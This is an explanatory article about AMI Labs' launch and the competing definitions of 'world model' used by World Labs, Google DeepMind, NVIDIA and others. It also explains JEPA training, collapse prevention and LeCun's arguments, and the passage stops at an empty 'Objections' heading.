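# AMI Labs and the other world-model projects at its launch in January 2026

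## The field that AMI Labs entered

Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs, or AMI Labs, is an artificial intelligence research company based in Paris. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, started it at the end of 2025 after twelve years at Meta. It works on world models, which represent the state of an environment and predict how it will change or look. The company says it aims to build systems that understand the real world, keep a lasting memory, reason and plan. It expects them to be used in fields including industrial process control, wearable devices, robotics and healthcare.

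LeCun presents world models as the way to move beyond large language models (LLMs), the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which learn mainly by predicting the next piece of text. When AMI Labs announced its plans in January 2026, World Labs, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA and several robot, car and video companies were already using the term "world model" for projects that had little in common. For example, World Labs sold 3D scenes that a designer could download, while Google DeepMind had a video that a player could steer.

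### State, action and prediction

A person pouring tea from a china pot uses a world model in the everyday sense. What the pourer sees is the observation. The state is how things actually are, including facts the pourer cannot see, especially how much tea is left in the pot. Tilting the pot a little further is an action. Before tilting it, the pourer makes a prediction that the stream will thicken and the cup will fill within a second or two. This prediction depends on both the state and the action, because a full pot gushes at an angle where a nearly empty one only drips. An experienced pourer can also predict that another ten seconds of pouring would flood the saucer, without having to try it.

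Oh (2026), in *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI*, expresses the same idea in the notation of reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error. At time $t$ the environment is in state $s_t$, the agent takes action $a_t$, and the environment moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$, where the vertical bar means "given". A world model in this traditional sense is a learned approximation of that probability. Oh attributes much of the appeal to the absence of a goal from the formula, because an agent that has learned how its environment behaves can reuse the knowledge when the task changes. For example, an agent that knows how tea pours can use that knowledge to fill a cup or to empty the pot into the sink.

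A model is action-conditioned when its prediction depends on an action it receives as input. A model without that input may predict very well what a video will show next but still not help choose between two movements of a robot's arm.

A computer receives pixels or sensor readings rather than the state itself. This raw input contains a great many numbers, most of them irrelevant to the job. An encoder is the part of a model that turns it into a much shorter list of numbers, called a representation, latent or embedding. A good representation of the tea table would preserve the angle of the pot and the level in the cup, but could drop the pattern on the china. A generative model produces the data itself, such as pixels, text or 3D scenes. LLMs and the programs that make images and video on request are generative.

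A policy maps what a robot or agent observes directly to its next action. Someone who stops pouring at the right moment out of habit is following a policy. Planning takes longer because the agent predicts the results of several candidate actions and takes the best. To look more than one step ahead, it needs a rollout, a chain of predictions in which each predicted state is the input to the next, so a small early error can spoil every later prediction. Oh notes that many world models also draw each predicted state at random from a range of likely ones, so the same starting point can lead to several plausible futures.

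### From Craik to LeCun

The idea of a world model is older than the field of AI. In *The Nature of Explanation* (1943) the Scottish psychologist Kenneth Craik suggested that an organism might carry a "small-scale model" of external reality, and of its own possible actions, in its head. It could then try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arose. Craik meant "model" fairly literally, as a physical mechanism that works in the same way as the process it imitates. Five years later the psychologist Edward Tolman reported that rats that had learned a maze would take shortcuts they had never walked, which is hard to explain if a rat memorises only a sequence of turns. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) presents Tolman's result alongside Craik's proposal.

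Early AI planning programs had world models too, but people wrote them by hand as sets of logical statements. *Business World Model* (2026) dates the first proposals for learned models to the late twentieth century. In 1990 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber used recurrent neural networks, which carry information forward from one time step to the next, to model how an environment changes. Adequate tools for this approach took a long time to arrive. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), Schmidhuber returned to it twenty-eight years later with the same architecture but new tools.

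That return was a paper with David Ha, then at Google Brain. Goldman (2026) traces many of today's projects back to it in *Why the AI field's biggest names are betting billions on 'world models'*. In *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) used a simple racing game in which a car, seen from above, must cover a randomly generated track. They first let an agent drive at random 10,000 times and recorded the frames and actions. They used these recordings to train an encoder to compress each frame into 32 numbers. They then trained a recurrent network to predict the next 32 numbers from the current ones, the action and its memory of earlier steps. The network produced a probability distribution because many environments contain an element of chance. Finally, they trained the controller, a policy with 867 parameters, compared with about 4.8 million in the other two parts combined. The controller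 was the only part trained using the game's score.

With the encoder alone, the controller averaged 632 points over 100 trials, and the car wobbled and missed sharp corners. When Ha and Schmidhuber also gave the controller the recurrent network's internal state, which carried information about what was likely to come next, the average rose to 906. The game counts as solved at 900, and the best result on the public leaderboard had been 838. The controller still didn't plan in the sense given above, because it never rolled out alternatives.

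A second experiment used VizDoom, a research environment based on the shooting game Doom, in which the agent has to dodge fireballs. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the controller entirely inside the network's predictions, which they called a "dream", and then moved it to the real game, where it worked without further training. The paper therefore used world models in two ways, to inform an agent's decisions and to stand in for the environment while the agent practised. Ming-Yu Liu, a vice president at NVIDIA's Cosmos Lab, was referring to the second use when he described world models to Goldman as a "generative training facility".

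LeCun's own programme starts from decision-making. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), a position paper that reports no experiments, he asks how machines could learn as efficiently as humans and animals do, and how they could plan over both short and long periods. He proposes an agent built around a predictive world model that it can configure for the task at hand. The paper also introduced the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts the representation of missing or future input rather than the input itself. LeCun also holds that conventional LLMs lack world models in principle. Other researchers dispute this, and *Agentic Large Language Models* reviews studies supporting each side.

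### A launch in stages

Sources disagree about when AMI Labs began, mostly because they count from different events. LeCun confirmed on 18 November 2025 that he was leaving Meta, and on 18 December he named a chief executive for the new company, as Smith reported in *AI whiz Yann LeCun is already targeting a $3.5 billion valuation* (2025). The founding falls between those announcements. On 10 March 2026, Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026) put the company's age at under three months, which points to mid-December. The Next Web's *Yann LeCun just raised $1bn to prove the AI industry has got it wrong* (2026), published the same day, put the founding four months earlier, apparently counting from LeCun's departure from Meta.

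Sources differ on whether AMI Labs launched in January or March 2026. Quartz dates the company's website to January, and on 22 January MIT Technology Review published an interview with LeCun, *Yann LeCun's new venture is a contrarian bet against large language models*, in which he explained what AMI would build, why he preferred JEPA to generative models and who would run the company. Becher (2026), in *Yann LeCun Thinks We're Building AI All Wrong*, gives January as the launch. On 10 March the company announced its first funding round in a post headed *Official launch* (AMI Labs, 2026), and Goldman, writing in May, dates the launch to March. January is the better date for comparing ideas, because LeCun had set out the technical bet in public by the end of that month, although the company's own wording deserves some weight. The March post added investors and a list of four cities: Paris,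 New York, Montreal and Singapore.

AMI Labs lists seven founders on its website, without titles. LeCun is executive chairman and remains a professor at New York University. He told MIT Technology Review that he can manage people but does not like to. Alexandre LeBrun, the chief executive, runs the company day to day. LeBrun sold an earlier company, Wit.ai, to Meta, worked there under LeCun, and then founded Nabla, which makes AI software for doctors. Laurent Solly, formerly Meta's vice president for Europe, is chief operating officer.

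Three of the founders hold the senior research posts. Saining Xie, who came from Google DeepMind, is chief science officer. Pascale Fung, a former senior director of AI research at Meta, is chief research and innovation officer. Michael Rabbat, a former director of research science at Meta, is vice president of world models. The seventh founder, Min Lin, is head of AMI Singapore and a former principal research scientist at Sea, a Singapore internet company, according to a staff list compiled by French Tech Journal. Lin is the only founder with no time at Meta recorded in that list or the press reports.

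### The other projects in January 2026

Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford professor known for her work on computer vision, founded World Labs in 2024 to make AI better at working with three-dimensional space. Its product, Marble, opened to the public in November 2025. Marble turns a text prompt or pictures into a 3D scene that stays consistent from one viewpoint to the next. Users can move through the scene or export it to other software.

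Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, announced Genie 3 in August 2025 and at first gave access to a small group of testers. Genie 3 generates video that responds to the user's controls as it plays. For example, a user can roam a snowy mountain at dusk for several minutes and make it rain there, according to 蒋 (2026) in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, a Chinese-language survey of the field. On 29 January 2026, a week after LeCun's interview, Google opened Project Genie, an experimental application built on Genie 3, to US subscribers to its most expensive AI plan.

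The chip maker NVIDIA had released Cosmos, a family of models for developers of robots and self-driving cars, in January 2025. Developers can download the models, adapt them to their own machines and use them to generate video of physical scenes. Much of that video goes into training other systems.

Two companies with their own machines had gone further towards using world models in their daily work. 1X, which builds a humanoid household robot called NEO, presented a new version of its world model in January 2026. The model generates a short video of the robot carrying out a request, and a second component works out the movements needed to match the video. Wayve, a London developer of self-driving software, had been building its GAIA series of models since 2023. GAIA generates driving footage, including situations too dangerous to stage on a real road, and Wayve uses it to train and test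 its driving system.

The term "world model" had also spread to commercial video generation. Runway, a New York company known for tools that generate video clips for film-makers and advertisers, announced GWM-1, short for "general world model", in December 2025. It built GWM-1 on top of its latest video generator and offered versions for explorable scenes, talking characters and robotics.

| Organisation | Main releases by 31 January 2026 | What the system produces | Who could use it |
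|---|---|---|---|
| AMI Labs | None | – | – |
| World Labs | Marble (November 2025) | 3D scenes | The public |
| Google DeepMind | Genie 3 (August 2025); Project Genie (January 2026) | Video that a user can steer | Selected testers; then some US subscribers |
| NVIDIA | Cosmos (from January 2025) | Video of physical scenes | Any developer, by download |
| 1X | World model for NEO (January 2026) | Video of the robot's next movements | 1X itself |
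| Wayve | GAIA-1 (2023) to GAIA-3 (December 2025) | Driving video | Mainly Wayve itself |
| Runway | GWM-1 (December 2025) | Explorable scenes, characters, robot video | Limited access |

The empty row for AMI Labs somewhat understates its founders' earlier work. In June 2025 Meta released V-JEPA 2, a model that learns from video by predicting the representations of hidden regions. LeCun and Rabbat co-authored the paper on it, and 蒋 calls it the fullest public demonstration of the approach so far. But the model belongs to Meta, and AMI Labs was only about six weeks old at the end of January. In February, Becher reported LeBrun's estimate that the company would need about a year to develop the first things it could use in a product.

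## What each lab means by "world model"

When NVIDIA presented its Cosmos models in January 2025, it described a world model as "a digital twin of the world" for robots to learn from. In *World Models: Enabling the next AI revolution*, a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, LeCun listed things that world models should not be, including digital twins, world simulators, generative models and video generation systems. The list covers most of what his competitors were making. Google DeepMind had announced Genie 3 as a step towards world simulation, and Li had defined world models as a new type of generative model. However, the labs' definitions are closer to one another than LeCun's list suggests.

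### LeCun: the outcome of an intervention

LeCun defines a world model as a causal model that takes an observation of a system and an intervention on it, and "predicts the outcome of the intervention". The system can be a machine as well as a room or a road, and one of his examples is a jet engine with more than a thousand sensors. The model makes its predictions in what he calls an abstract representation space, which leaves out most of the detail. He also prefers the model to be differentiable, meaning that a program can calculate how a slight change in the intervention would change the predicted outcome. The program can then improve the intervention in small steps, with less trial and error.

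LeCun had a formal version of this by 2024. The calio blog (2026), in a post on world models, bases its own notation on it:

$$h_t = \mathrm{Enc}(x_t), \qquad s_{t+1} = \mathrm{Pred}(h_t, s_t, a_t, z_t)$$

Suppose a robot's camera faces a glass of water near the edge of a table. The image is the observation $x_t$, and the encoder turns it into a representation $h_t$. The previous state estimate $s_t$ carries information from earlier images, such as the fact that the glass is full, which still matters if a cereal box now blocks the view. The proposed action $a_t$ is a push. The last input, $z_t$, stands for anything relevant that the robot can't observe, such as a wet patch under the glass. The output $s_{t+1}$ is an estimate of the state after the push.

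The unobserved variable $z_t$ allows for more than one outcome from the same action, as probability does in Oh's formula. With the same push, one value of $z_t$ might leave the glass teetering and another might send it to the floor. In *Objective-Driven AI* (2024), a lecture at Harvard, LeCun said that a planner can draw values of $z$ at random or try a set of them. It can then pick the action with the best average result, or the one whose worst result is least bad.

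AMI Labs describes world models more loosely on its website than LeCun did in his Brown lecture. The company says it is developing world models that learn abstract representations of sensor data and predict in representation space. It then mentions action-conditioned world models as the ones that let an agent plan, which makes actions look optional. In the lecture, LeCun included actions in his description of what a world model should be.

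### Li: a consistent world that someone can see

In *From Words to Worlds*, an essay on spatial intelligence published on 10 November, Li (2025) asks for world models that are generative, multimodal and interactive. A generative model can make worlds "with perceptual, geometrical, and physical consistency", and the present state of each world must follow from its past. A multimodal model accepts partial information as pictures, video, depth maps, text, gestures or actions, and fills in as complete a world as it can. If the prompt to an interactive model includes an action or a goal, the output must include the next state of the world.

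Li does not say how the model should store that state, and she says researchers are still exploring whether to represent geometry explicitly or implicitly. But she thinks a universal world model must be able to output an explicit, observable state, because many uses depend on one. An architect, for instance, cannot measure a doorway in a list of numbers that only the model can decode. Li does not require the model to choose actions, though she calls it "conceivable" that more powerful models, given a goal, would also predict the next actions.

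World Labs has since broadened its use of the term. In *A Functional Taxonomy of World Models* (June 2026), Li and her team called "world model" one of the most overloaded terms in AI and sorted the systems by what they output. Renderers output pixels for people to look at, simulators output the state of the world, and planners output actions. They classed Genie 3 and their own real-time video model, RTFM, as renderers, and described Marble as a first step towards simulation. World Labs announced its next model that September in *Atlas* (2026), where its definition of world models included helping robots plan actions. Li had treated this as a future possibility ten months earlier.

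### Google DeepMind: a place for agents to practise

*Genie 3* (Parker-Holder and Fruchter, 2025) defines world models as AI systems that use their understanding of the world "to simulate aspects of it". This lets agents predict how an environment will evolve and how their own actions will affect it. The product page, *Create your own worlds*, gives a shorter definition that omits the word "aspects". Neither text explains what counts as understanding, so in practice the definition depends on simulation and the response to actions.

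Parker-Holder and Fruchter want such models mainly as training grounds for other AI systems. They tried this with SIMA, a Google DeepMind agent that carries out instructions in virtual worlds. SIMA had a goal and sent movement commands to Genie 3, which generated the consequences without receiving the goal. The world model therefore replaced the environment, much as Ha and Schmidhuber's "dream" had, and SIMA chose all the actions.

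Some methods, such as Gaussian splats (3D scenes stored as large numbers of small coloured blobs), give consistent places to move through but need an explicit 3D representation. Genie 3 doesn't use one, and Parker-Holder and Fruchter present this as an advantage, arguing that its worlds are more dynamic because the model creates them frame by frame.

### NVIDIA: the next frame after a perturbation

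NVIDIA (2025), in *Cosmos World Foundation Model Platform for Physical AI*, gives a definition that fits on one line:

$$\hat{x}_{t+1} = \mathcal{W}(x_{0:t},\, c_t)$$

Here $x_{0:t}$ is a video of the world up to the present, $c_t$ is a "perturbation", and $\hat{x}_{t+1}$ is the predicted next observation. The perturbation can be a robot's action, a random disturbance, or a description in words.

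LeCun's formula starts with an image and ends with a state, while NVIDIA's starts and ends with video. NVIDIA nevertheless calls the output "the future state of the world" in the caption to its diagram, and its developer blog also defines a world model as something that predicts future states. The announcement of a later model, *Cosmos-Predict2.5*, describes it as predicting the future state "in the form of video". The difference between a state and a video matters when something is out of sight. If the cereal box hides the glass, the next frame can be correct in every pixel without showing whether the glass is still standing.

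In its paper, NVIDIA lists five uses for a world model: testing a robot's policy, giving a new policy a head start, training a policy, planning, and producing synthetic training data. It gives planning no special status and reports no experiments on any of the five.

### Where the definitions part

| Definition | Must it take actions as input? | Must it produce something a person can see? | Must the state be explicit 3D? | Must it serve to choose actions? |
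|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun (April 2026) | Yes | No | No | Yes, although a separate search does the choosing |
| Li (November 2025) | It must be able to | Yes | No, but it must be able to output an explicit state | No |
| Google DeepMind (August 2025) | Yes | Not stated; Genie 3 produces video | No | No; an agent chooses |
| NVIDIA (January 2025) | It needs a perturbation, which may be text | Yes, video | No | No; planning is one of five uses |

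None of the four definitions requires explicit 3D inside the model, although much of the press coverage of World Labs is about 3D. Explicit 3D is a feature of Marble more than of Li's definition. The definitions differ most in the column on visible output, which Li requires and LeCun thinks a world model should do without.

*Critiques of World Models*, by Xing, Deng and colleagues (2025), defines a world model by its purpose, which is to simulate "all actionable possibilities of the real world" so that an agent can reason and act. It uses the same reinforcement-learning formula as Oh, but its idea of the world is much broader, because its examples include social situations and a person's state of mind as well as moving objects. The paper also previews the group's own world model, PAN, so the group had a stake in how the term is defined.

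*World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey, arranges the criteria into three levels of claims, each including the one below it. A plausible model keeps its states consistent, so a glass that has fallen stays on the floor. In a controllable model, interventions also have the right effects, so a harder push sends the glass further. An actionable model also improves decisions, so a robot that consults it would break fewer glasses.

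### Five hard cases

In a **static 3D scene**, such as a generated kitchen, a visitor can walk round the table but cannot push the glass on it. LeCun's definition excludes the kitchen because nothing in it changes, so there is no outcome to predict. Google DeepMind's excludes it because the environment never evolves. Li calls Marble a world model, but walking round a table does not change the state of the kitchen, so a program that makes only such scenes is hardly interactive in her sense. The 2026 taxonomy includes motionless scenes because it requires a simulator's output to be "geometrically, physically or dynamically faithful", and the "or" means that geometry alone is enough. NVIDIA's formula excludes a stored scene, which predicts nothing, but NVIDIA adapted one Cosmos model to take camera positions as input, so it does accept a change of viewpoint as a perturbation. *This Week in Robotic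 Learning (TWIRL) #5*, a newsletter, gives static scenes their own category and compares them to Google Street View.

A video generator with no action input turns a prompt such as "a glass falls off a table" into a clip. As the calio post explains, many such programs model the whole clip at once given the prompt, $p(x_{1:T} \mid c)$, so an agent cannot go back to the same starting point and try a gentler push. LeCun's definition excludes the generator because it lacks actions and because it produces pixels. The generator also fails Li's test of interactivity and half of Google DeepMind's definition, although Parker-Holder and Fruchter count their company's video generator, Veo, as progress towards world simulation. NVIDIA's definition can admit the generator if it continues an existing video and the prompt describes a change. Xing and colleagues exclude video generators such as OpenAI's Sora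 because a fixed clip gives an agent no alternatives to compare.

**A JEPA encoder trained without actions.** Meta trained the V-JEPA 2 encoder on about 22 million videos with no record of anyone's actions. The encoder alone only describes its input. With the predictor trained alongside it, it can predict missing patches of video, but not the effects of a push. The pair arguably satisfies the wording on AMI's website, but it doesn't meet the definition in LeCun's Brown lecture, which requires actions. The V-JEPA 2 team later added actions by training a new predictor on a smaller set of robot recordings. Neither version produces visual output, so Li's and NVIDIA's definitions exclude both. Google DeepMind's wording fits the later version fairly well, because a robot can use it to predict the effects of its actions.

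**A hand-written physics engine**, the kind game studios and engineers use, is a program in which people have written out the equations for falling, sliding and colliding. It can predict where a pushed glass will land, often more accurately than a trained model. It fails Li's 2025 test because it cannot build a world from a photograph or a sentence, but it fits the World Labs category of simulators. NVIDIA's formula excludes it because it takes no video input, and Google DeepMind's definition covers only AI systems. It is unclear whether LeCun would count it. He rejects world simulators, but he also calls world models an old idea from optimal control and cites work from 1962, when engineers wrote the equations themselves. According to the TWIRL newsletter, it is disputed whether anything without a neural network counts. Xing and colleagues describe the rules of Go, which AlphaGo used to look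 ahead, as a known and trivial world model, and a physics engine would qualify by the same reasoning.

An LLM told that a hand is pushing a glass off a table might reply that the glass will fall and probably smash. This exchange contains a state, an action and a predicted next state, all in words, which appears to satisfy the first half of LeCun's definition. But in the Brown lecture he said that LLM-based agents go straight from state to action with no way of imagining the effects. He would also object that an LLM predicts words rather than abstract representations.

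The point about abstraction is weaker than it looks, because language also leaves out detail. Xing and colleagues suggest that language is itself a kind of representation space, one that people made, and "it will smash" doesn't specify where every splinter lands. A better reason for doubt is that the sentence omits things a robot would need, such as how hard it can push before the glass falls. Dubois (2026), in *From Tokens to States*, treats LLMs as a special case of world models. Li's and NVIDIA's definitions exclude LLMs, but Google DeepMind's does not clearly exclude them. An LLM may also reach a correct answer through something less coherent than a world model. Quanta Magazine says LLMs appear to learn "bags of heuristics", many separate rules of thumb that work in particular situations and may contradict one another.

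### The quarrel over the word

Some researchers would rather not use the term "world model." In slides for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, Gu (2026) quotes the computer vision researcher Jitendra Malik as saying that control theorists already had a good name, "dynamics model," which they have used since 1960. Malik blames the newer term for much of the present confusion. Gu defines a world model as the "model" in model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns how its environment behaves and uses that knowledge to act.

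In August 2026 LeCun told Malik that people should not confuse world models with video generation. Lucas Beyer, another computer vision researcher, replied that this differed from LeCun's earlier stance. LeCun's earlier work and lectures partly support Beyer. In 2016 LeCun co-wrote a paper on predicting the next frames of a video, pixel by pixel. In his 2024 Harvard lecture he still used the phrase "generative world models", while arguing that generative architectures do not work for images. In an April 2026 lecture he listed generative models among the things world models should not be, but elsewhere in the lecture he compared generative models and JEPA as two world-model architectures. His technical opinion had hardly changed in those two years, but he had become less willing to call generative models world models, though he was not yet consistent about it.

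Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist who studies abstraction in people and machines, doubts that the term "world model" has a settled meaning. In *LLMs and World Models, Part 1*, she asks what it might mean before turning to the evidence that LLMs have one. To show how divided the field is, she cites a 2022 survey in which language researchers split almost evenly on whether a model trained only on text could ever understand language in some non-trivial sense. People who disagree about understanding will probably also disagree about what counts as evidence that a program has a world model.

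*World Models: A Comprehensive Survey* (2026) finds no universally accepted definition of "world model". It suggests separating "predictive world models", which forecast the results of actions, from "generative world simulators", which produce realistic sensory data and may or may not allow control. V-JEPA 2 fits the first category and ordinary video generators fit the second, but Genie 3 could go in either because it produces realistic video and responds to actions. *WorldFoundry* (November 2026) counts a model as simulating a world, rather than merely synthesising observations, only if it keeps a lasting representation of its environment, predicts coherent changes and responds to actions.

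*A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, defines a world model as a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next, built with limited computing power. It distinguishes people who want a world model mainly to understand the present from those who want it mainly to predict the future, a division that the French data protection authority also describes in *From language models to world models*. The Shanghai researchers put understanding first and disagree with both Li and LeCun. They object that Li's categories of renderers, simulators and planners classify outputs, when a single internal model might produce all three. World Labs also expects its categories to merge, so the remaining objection is that the taxonomy does not explain how to build the internal model.

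### What the labs really disagree about

Several of these arguments would disappear if people chose different words. No experiment could show whether a program that generates static 3D kitchens is a world model. The label doesn't change what a designer gets from it, and "3D scene generator" describes it better. "Generative" is also used in two ways. Xing and colleagues use it for any model that produces possible future states, including states in a representation space, while LeCun uses it for models that reproduce the data itself. The labs also disagree less about "simulator" than they seem to, because LeCun objects to predicting every detail and Google DeepMind's fuller definition covers only "aspects" of the world.

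Other disagreements are about more than vocabulary. One is whether a model should have to reproduce what it observes during training. LeCun thinks this wastes effort on unpredictable details. The Shanghai team agrees that pixel-perfect reconstruction should not be the goal, but argues that a poor reconstruction shows what information the representation has lost. Xing and colleagues go further and want training to stay tied to the observed data. The Shanghai team says only testing can settle how much reconstruction matters.

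The other disagreement is over whether one kind of knowledge is enough for everything. World Labs expects that a model with a real understanding of a cup on a table could draw it from any angle, simulate a push and plan how to pick it up. LeCun thinks learning to draw the cup is a poor way to learn what happens when it is pushed. Either side could be wrong, and testing robots on real objects could help show which.

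## Predicting representations: AMI's technical bet

A JEPA learns by predicting representations, which it never has to turn back into pixels. AMI Labs is betting that a model trained this way will learn more about how the physical world behaves than one trained to generate video.

### Filling in the gaps

V-JEPA 2, the video model that LeCun and Rabbat worked on at Meta, applies the procedure at full scale. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) describes how the program first cuts a training clip into blocks, each 16 pixels high, 16 pixels wide and two frames deep. A 16-frame clip of 256 by 256 pixels yields 2,048 blocks. The program then deletes some of them. If the clip shows a ball falling towards a peg, the deleted blocks might include those that show the ball after it hits the peg.

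The encoder turns each remaining block into a representation. A second network, the predictor, receives these representations along with placeholders that mark where the missing blocks were, and guesses the representation of each missing block. To check the guesses the program needs right answers, so another copy of the encoder, called the target encoder, processes the whole clip with nothing deleted. The program compares the guesses with the answers at the missing positions only. It then adjusts the encoder and the predictor to shrink the difference. In symbols, training minimises

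$$\left\lVert\, P_\phi\big(\Delta_y,\, E_\theta(x)\big) - \mathrm{sg}\big(E_{\bar\theta}(y)\big) \right\rVert_1$$

where $y$ is the full clip, $x$ is the clip with holes, $E$ is the encoder, $P$ is the predictor and $\Delta_y$ stands for the placeholders. The letters $\theta$ and $\phi$ stand for the adjustable numbers inside the two networks. The double bars with the subscript 1 are an instruction to subtract the answer from the guess, number by number, and add up the sizes of the differences.

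Pixels appear in this formula only as input. If the encoder leaves out the grain of the wooden peg, the formula does not penalize the predictor for getting the grain wrong.

### Collapse

One useless solution to the formula is for the encoder to turn every clip into the same list of numbers, say all zeros. The predictor can then always output zeros, and the error is zero. This failure is called collapse. In a milder form, the representations still differ from clip to clip, but only along a few of the available dimensions. A model that predicts pixels can't collapse this way, because the video itself determines the correct output.

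V-JEPA 2 relies on a slowly updated target encoder. Training never adjusts this copy directly. Its numbers $\bar\theta$ are a running average of the main encoder's numbers,

$$\bar\theta \leftarrow m\,\bar\theta + (1-m)\,\theta$$

with $m$ just below 1. The "sg" in the loss, short for stop-gradient, prevents the program from improving its score by moving the answer towards the guess. In practice this usually keeps the representations varied. But a constant encoder would still score a perfect zero, so the loss does not rule collapse out. Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, point out that the procedure does not in general minimise any well-defined objective, which makes it hard to explain why it works.

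Balestriero and LeCun (2025), in *LeJEPA*, compare the search for such safeguards to "a game of Whac-A-Mole". They replace them all with one penalty, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), which pushes the representations of a batch of images towards a bell curve of the same width in every direction. A constant encoder incurs a large penalty because it maps every image to the same point, which is far from a bell curve.

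Checking the shape of a cloud of points in hundreds of dimensions is difficult. SIGReg therefore picks $M$ random directions $u^{(1)}, \dots, u^{(M)}$, projects the representations $Z$ onto each, and applies a statistical test $T$ that measures how far the resulting single column of numbers is from a bell curve. The full loss adds the average result to the prediction error:

$$\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z) = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} T\big(Z u^{(m)}\big), \qquad \mathcal{L} = (1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{pred}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

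Harald Cramér and Herman Wold proved in 1936 that a cloud of points with the right shape along every direction has the right shape overall. The program needs only a few directions at each step because it draws new ones each time. Balestriero and LeCun found that 16 new directions per step could beat a fixed set of thousands. The weight $\lambda$ is the main setting left to choose, and they recommend 0.05. LeJEPA needs neither a stop-gradient nor a separate target encoder.

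Balestriero and LeCun chose the bell curve because nobody knows in advance what people will use the representation for. If the representation spreads widely in one direction and hardly at all in another, a simple program built on top of it will do badly at any task that depends on the narrow direction. They prove that, under certain conditions, the evenly spread bell curve gives the smallest worst-case error.

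### A ball and a peg

Now suppose that the ball bounces off the peg and lands at −1 or +1 with equal chance, and that nothing in the clip reveals which. A model must name a single landing place $p$, and training charges it the squared distance from the truth. Its average cost is

$$\tfrac12(p-1)^2 + \tfrac12(p+1)^2 = p^2 + 1$$

which is smallest at $p = 0$, directly under the peg, where the ball never lands. A model that predicted pixels under the same rule would draw two faint balls, one on each side. The absolute error that V-JEPA 2 uses would not settle the matter either, because every $p$ from −1 to +1 then has the same average cost of 1.

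A JEPA can avoid the problem by changing what it has to predict. If the encoder keeps only the ball's height, the predictor is right every time, because the ball falls the same way on both sides. The predictor is also right every time if the encoder discards everything and outputs a constant. The prediction error is the same for both encoders, but SIGReg penalizes the constant because, unlike a suitably rescaled height, it can't follow a bell curve.

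An encoder that outputs two numbers must also represent something that varies independently of height. It could use the landing side, which would add some prediction error. The ball's colour would add less, because it stays the same throughout the clip. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove something similar for a simplified JEPA, which keeps the features that agree best between the two members of each training pair. Training therefore favours features that are easy to predict, whether or not they are useful.

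If the encoder does keep the landing side, the averaging problem returns, because the predictor's best single guess is somewhere between the representations of a ball on the left and a ball on the right. LeCun's general definition of a world model allows for this with the extra input $z_t$, which V-JEPA 2 and LeWorldModel don't have.

### The argument from unpredictability

LeCun's argument for JEPA starts from the difference between text and sensor data. Text consists of items from a finite list, whereas video and other sensor readings are continuous, high-dimensional and noisy, as AMI Labs says on its website.

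His next premise is that much of this data is unpredictable, either because it is noisy or because the sensors capture only part of what matters. For example, the ball may have struck the peg left of centre by a distance too small for any camera to show.

LeCun concludes from this that a model required to produce every detail of the future will fail. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, he explains why LLMs avoid this problem. An LLM can't predict the next word with certainty either, but it can assign a probability to every word in its vocabulary. Nobody knows how to do the same for every possible video frame, and he calls the calculation mathematically intractable. Some developers cut frames into squares and treat the squares like words, which he says "doesn't work that well".

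LeCun's remedy is to predict in an abstract space that leaves out what cannot be predicted. He says this is how science works. The ideal gas law, $PV = nRT$, relates the pressure of a gas to its volume and temperature without tracking individual molecules. He told MIT Technology Review that JEPA learns the underlying rules of the world by observation, much as a baby learns about gravity.

The weak point is the claim about failure, because "producing every detail" can mean two things. If it means predicting the exact outcome, the claim is true, but few users need that. A film-maker who wants a windy forest does not care where each leaf ends up. If it means producing one believable set of details, commercial video generators already do it. LeCun's conclusion needs a more modest claim, that a model which uses capacity to generate believable leaves has less left for learning how things move.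 That may well be right, but it is a claim about efficiency that only experiments can settle.

The gas law also supports his argument less than it seems to. Physicists kept pressure and temperature because they had a use for them, but a JEPA is trained without a particular use to guide which information it keeps.

### What a four-year-old has seen

LeCun also argues from the amount of data available. In his 2024 Harvard lecture he assumed an LLM trained on $10^{13}$ tokens, or pieces of words, at two bytes each. That makes $2 \times 10^{13}$ bytes, which would take a person about 170,000 years to read at eight hours a day. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours. LeCun assumed that the two million fibres of the optic nerves each carry about ten bytes a second, which gives

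$$16{,}000 \times 3{,}600 \times 2{,}000{,}000 \times 10 \approx 1.15 \times 10^{15} \text{ bytes}$$

or more than fifty times as much as the LLM. In later talks he put the nerve fibres at one byte a second and used a larger body of text, so both totals came to roughly $10^{14}$ bytes. The child's lead had vanished, but the comparison still made his main point, that four years of looking supply as much raw data as nearly all the public text on the internet.

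However, a large amount of raw data can contain little information. In a 2025 critique of world models, Xing and colleagues object that video is highly repetitive, while text condenses what people have learned, including much that no camera can see. A child who stares at a wall for an hour receives billions of bytes but learns very little. Even without sight, children born blind learn that dropped things fall.

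V-JEPA 2's training collection contains more than a million hours of video, over sixty times as long as a four-year-old has been awake, yet nobody would say that the model understands the world as well as the child does. The video has a much lower resolution than the eye, and a child can also touch and throw things, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, the amount of visual data is probably not what current models lack most. The comparison is also not evidence for JEPA in particular, since a video generator can learn from the same footage.

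### Objections

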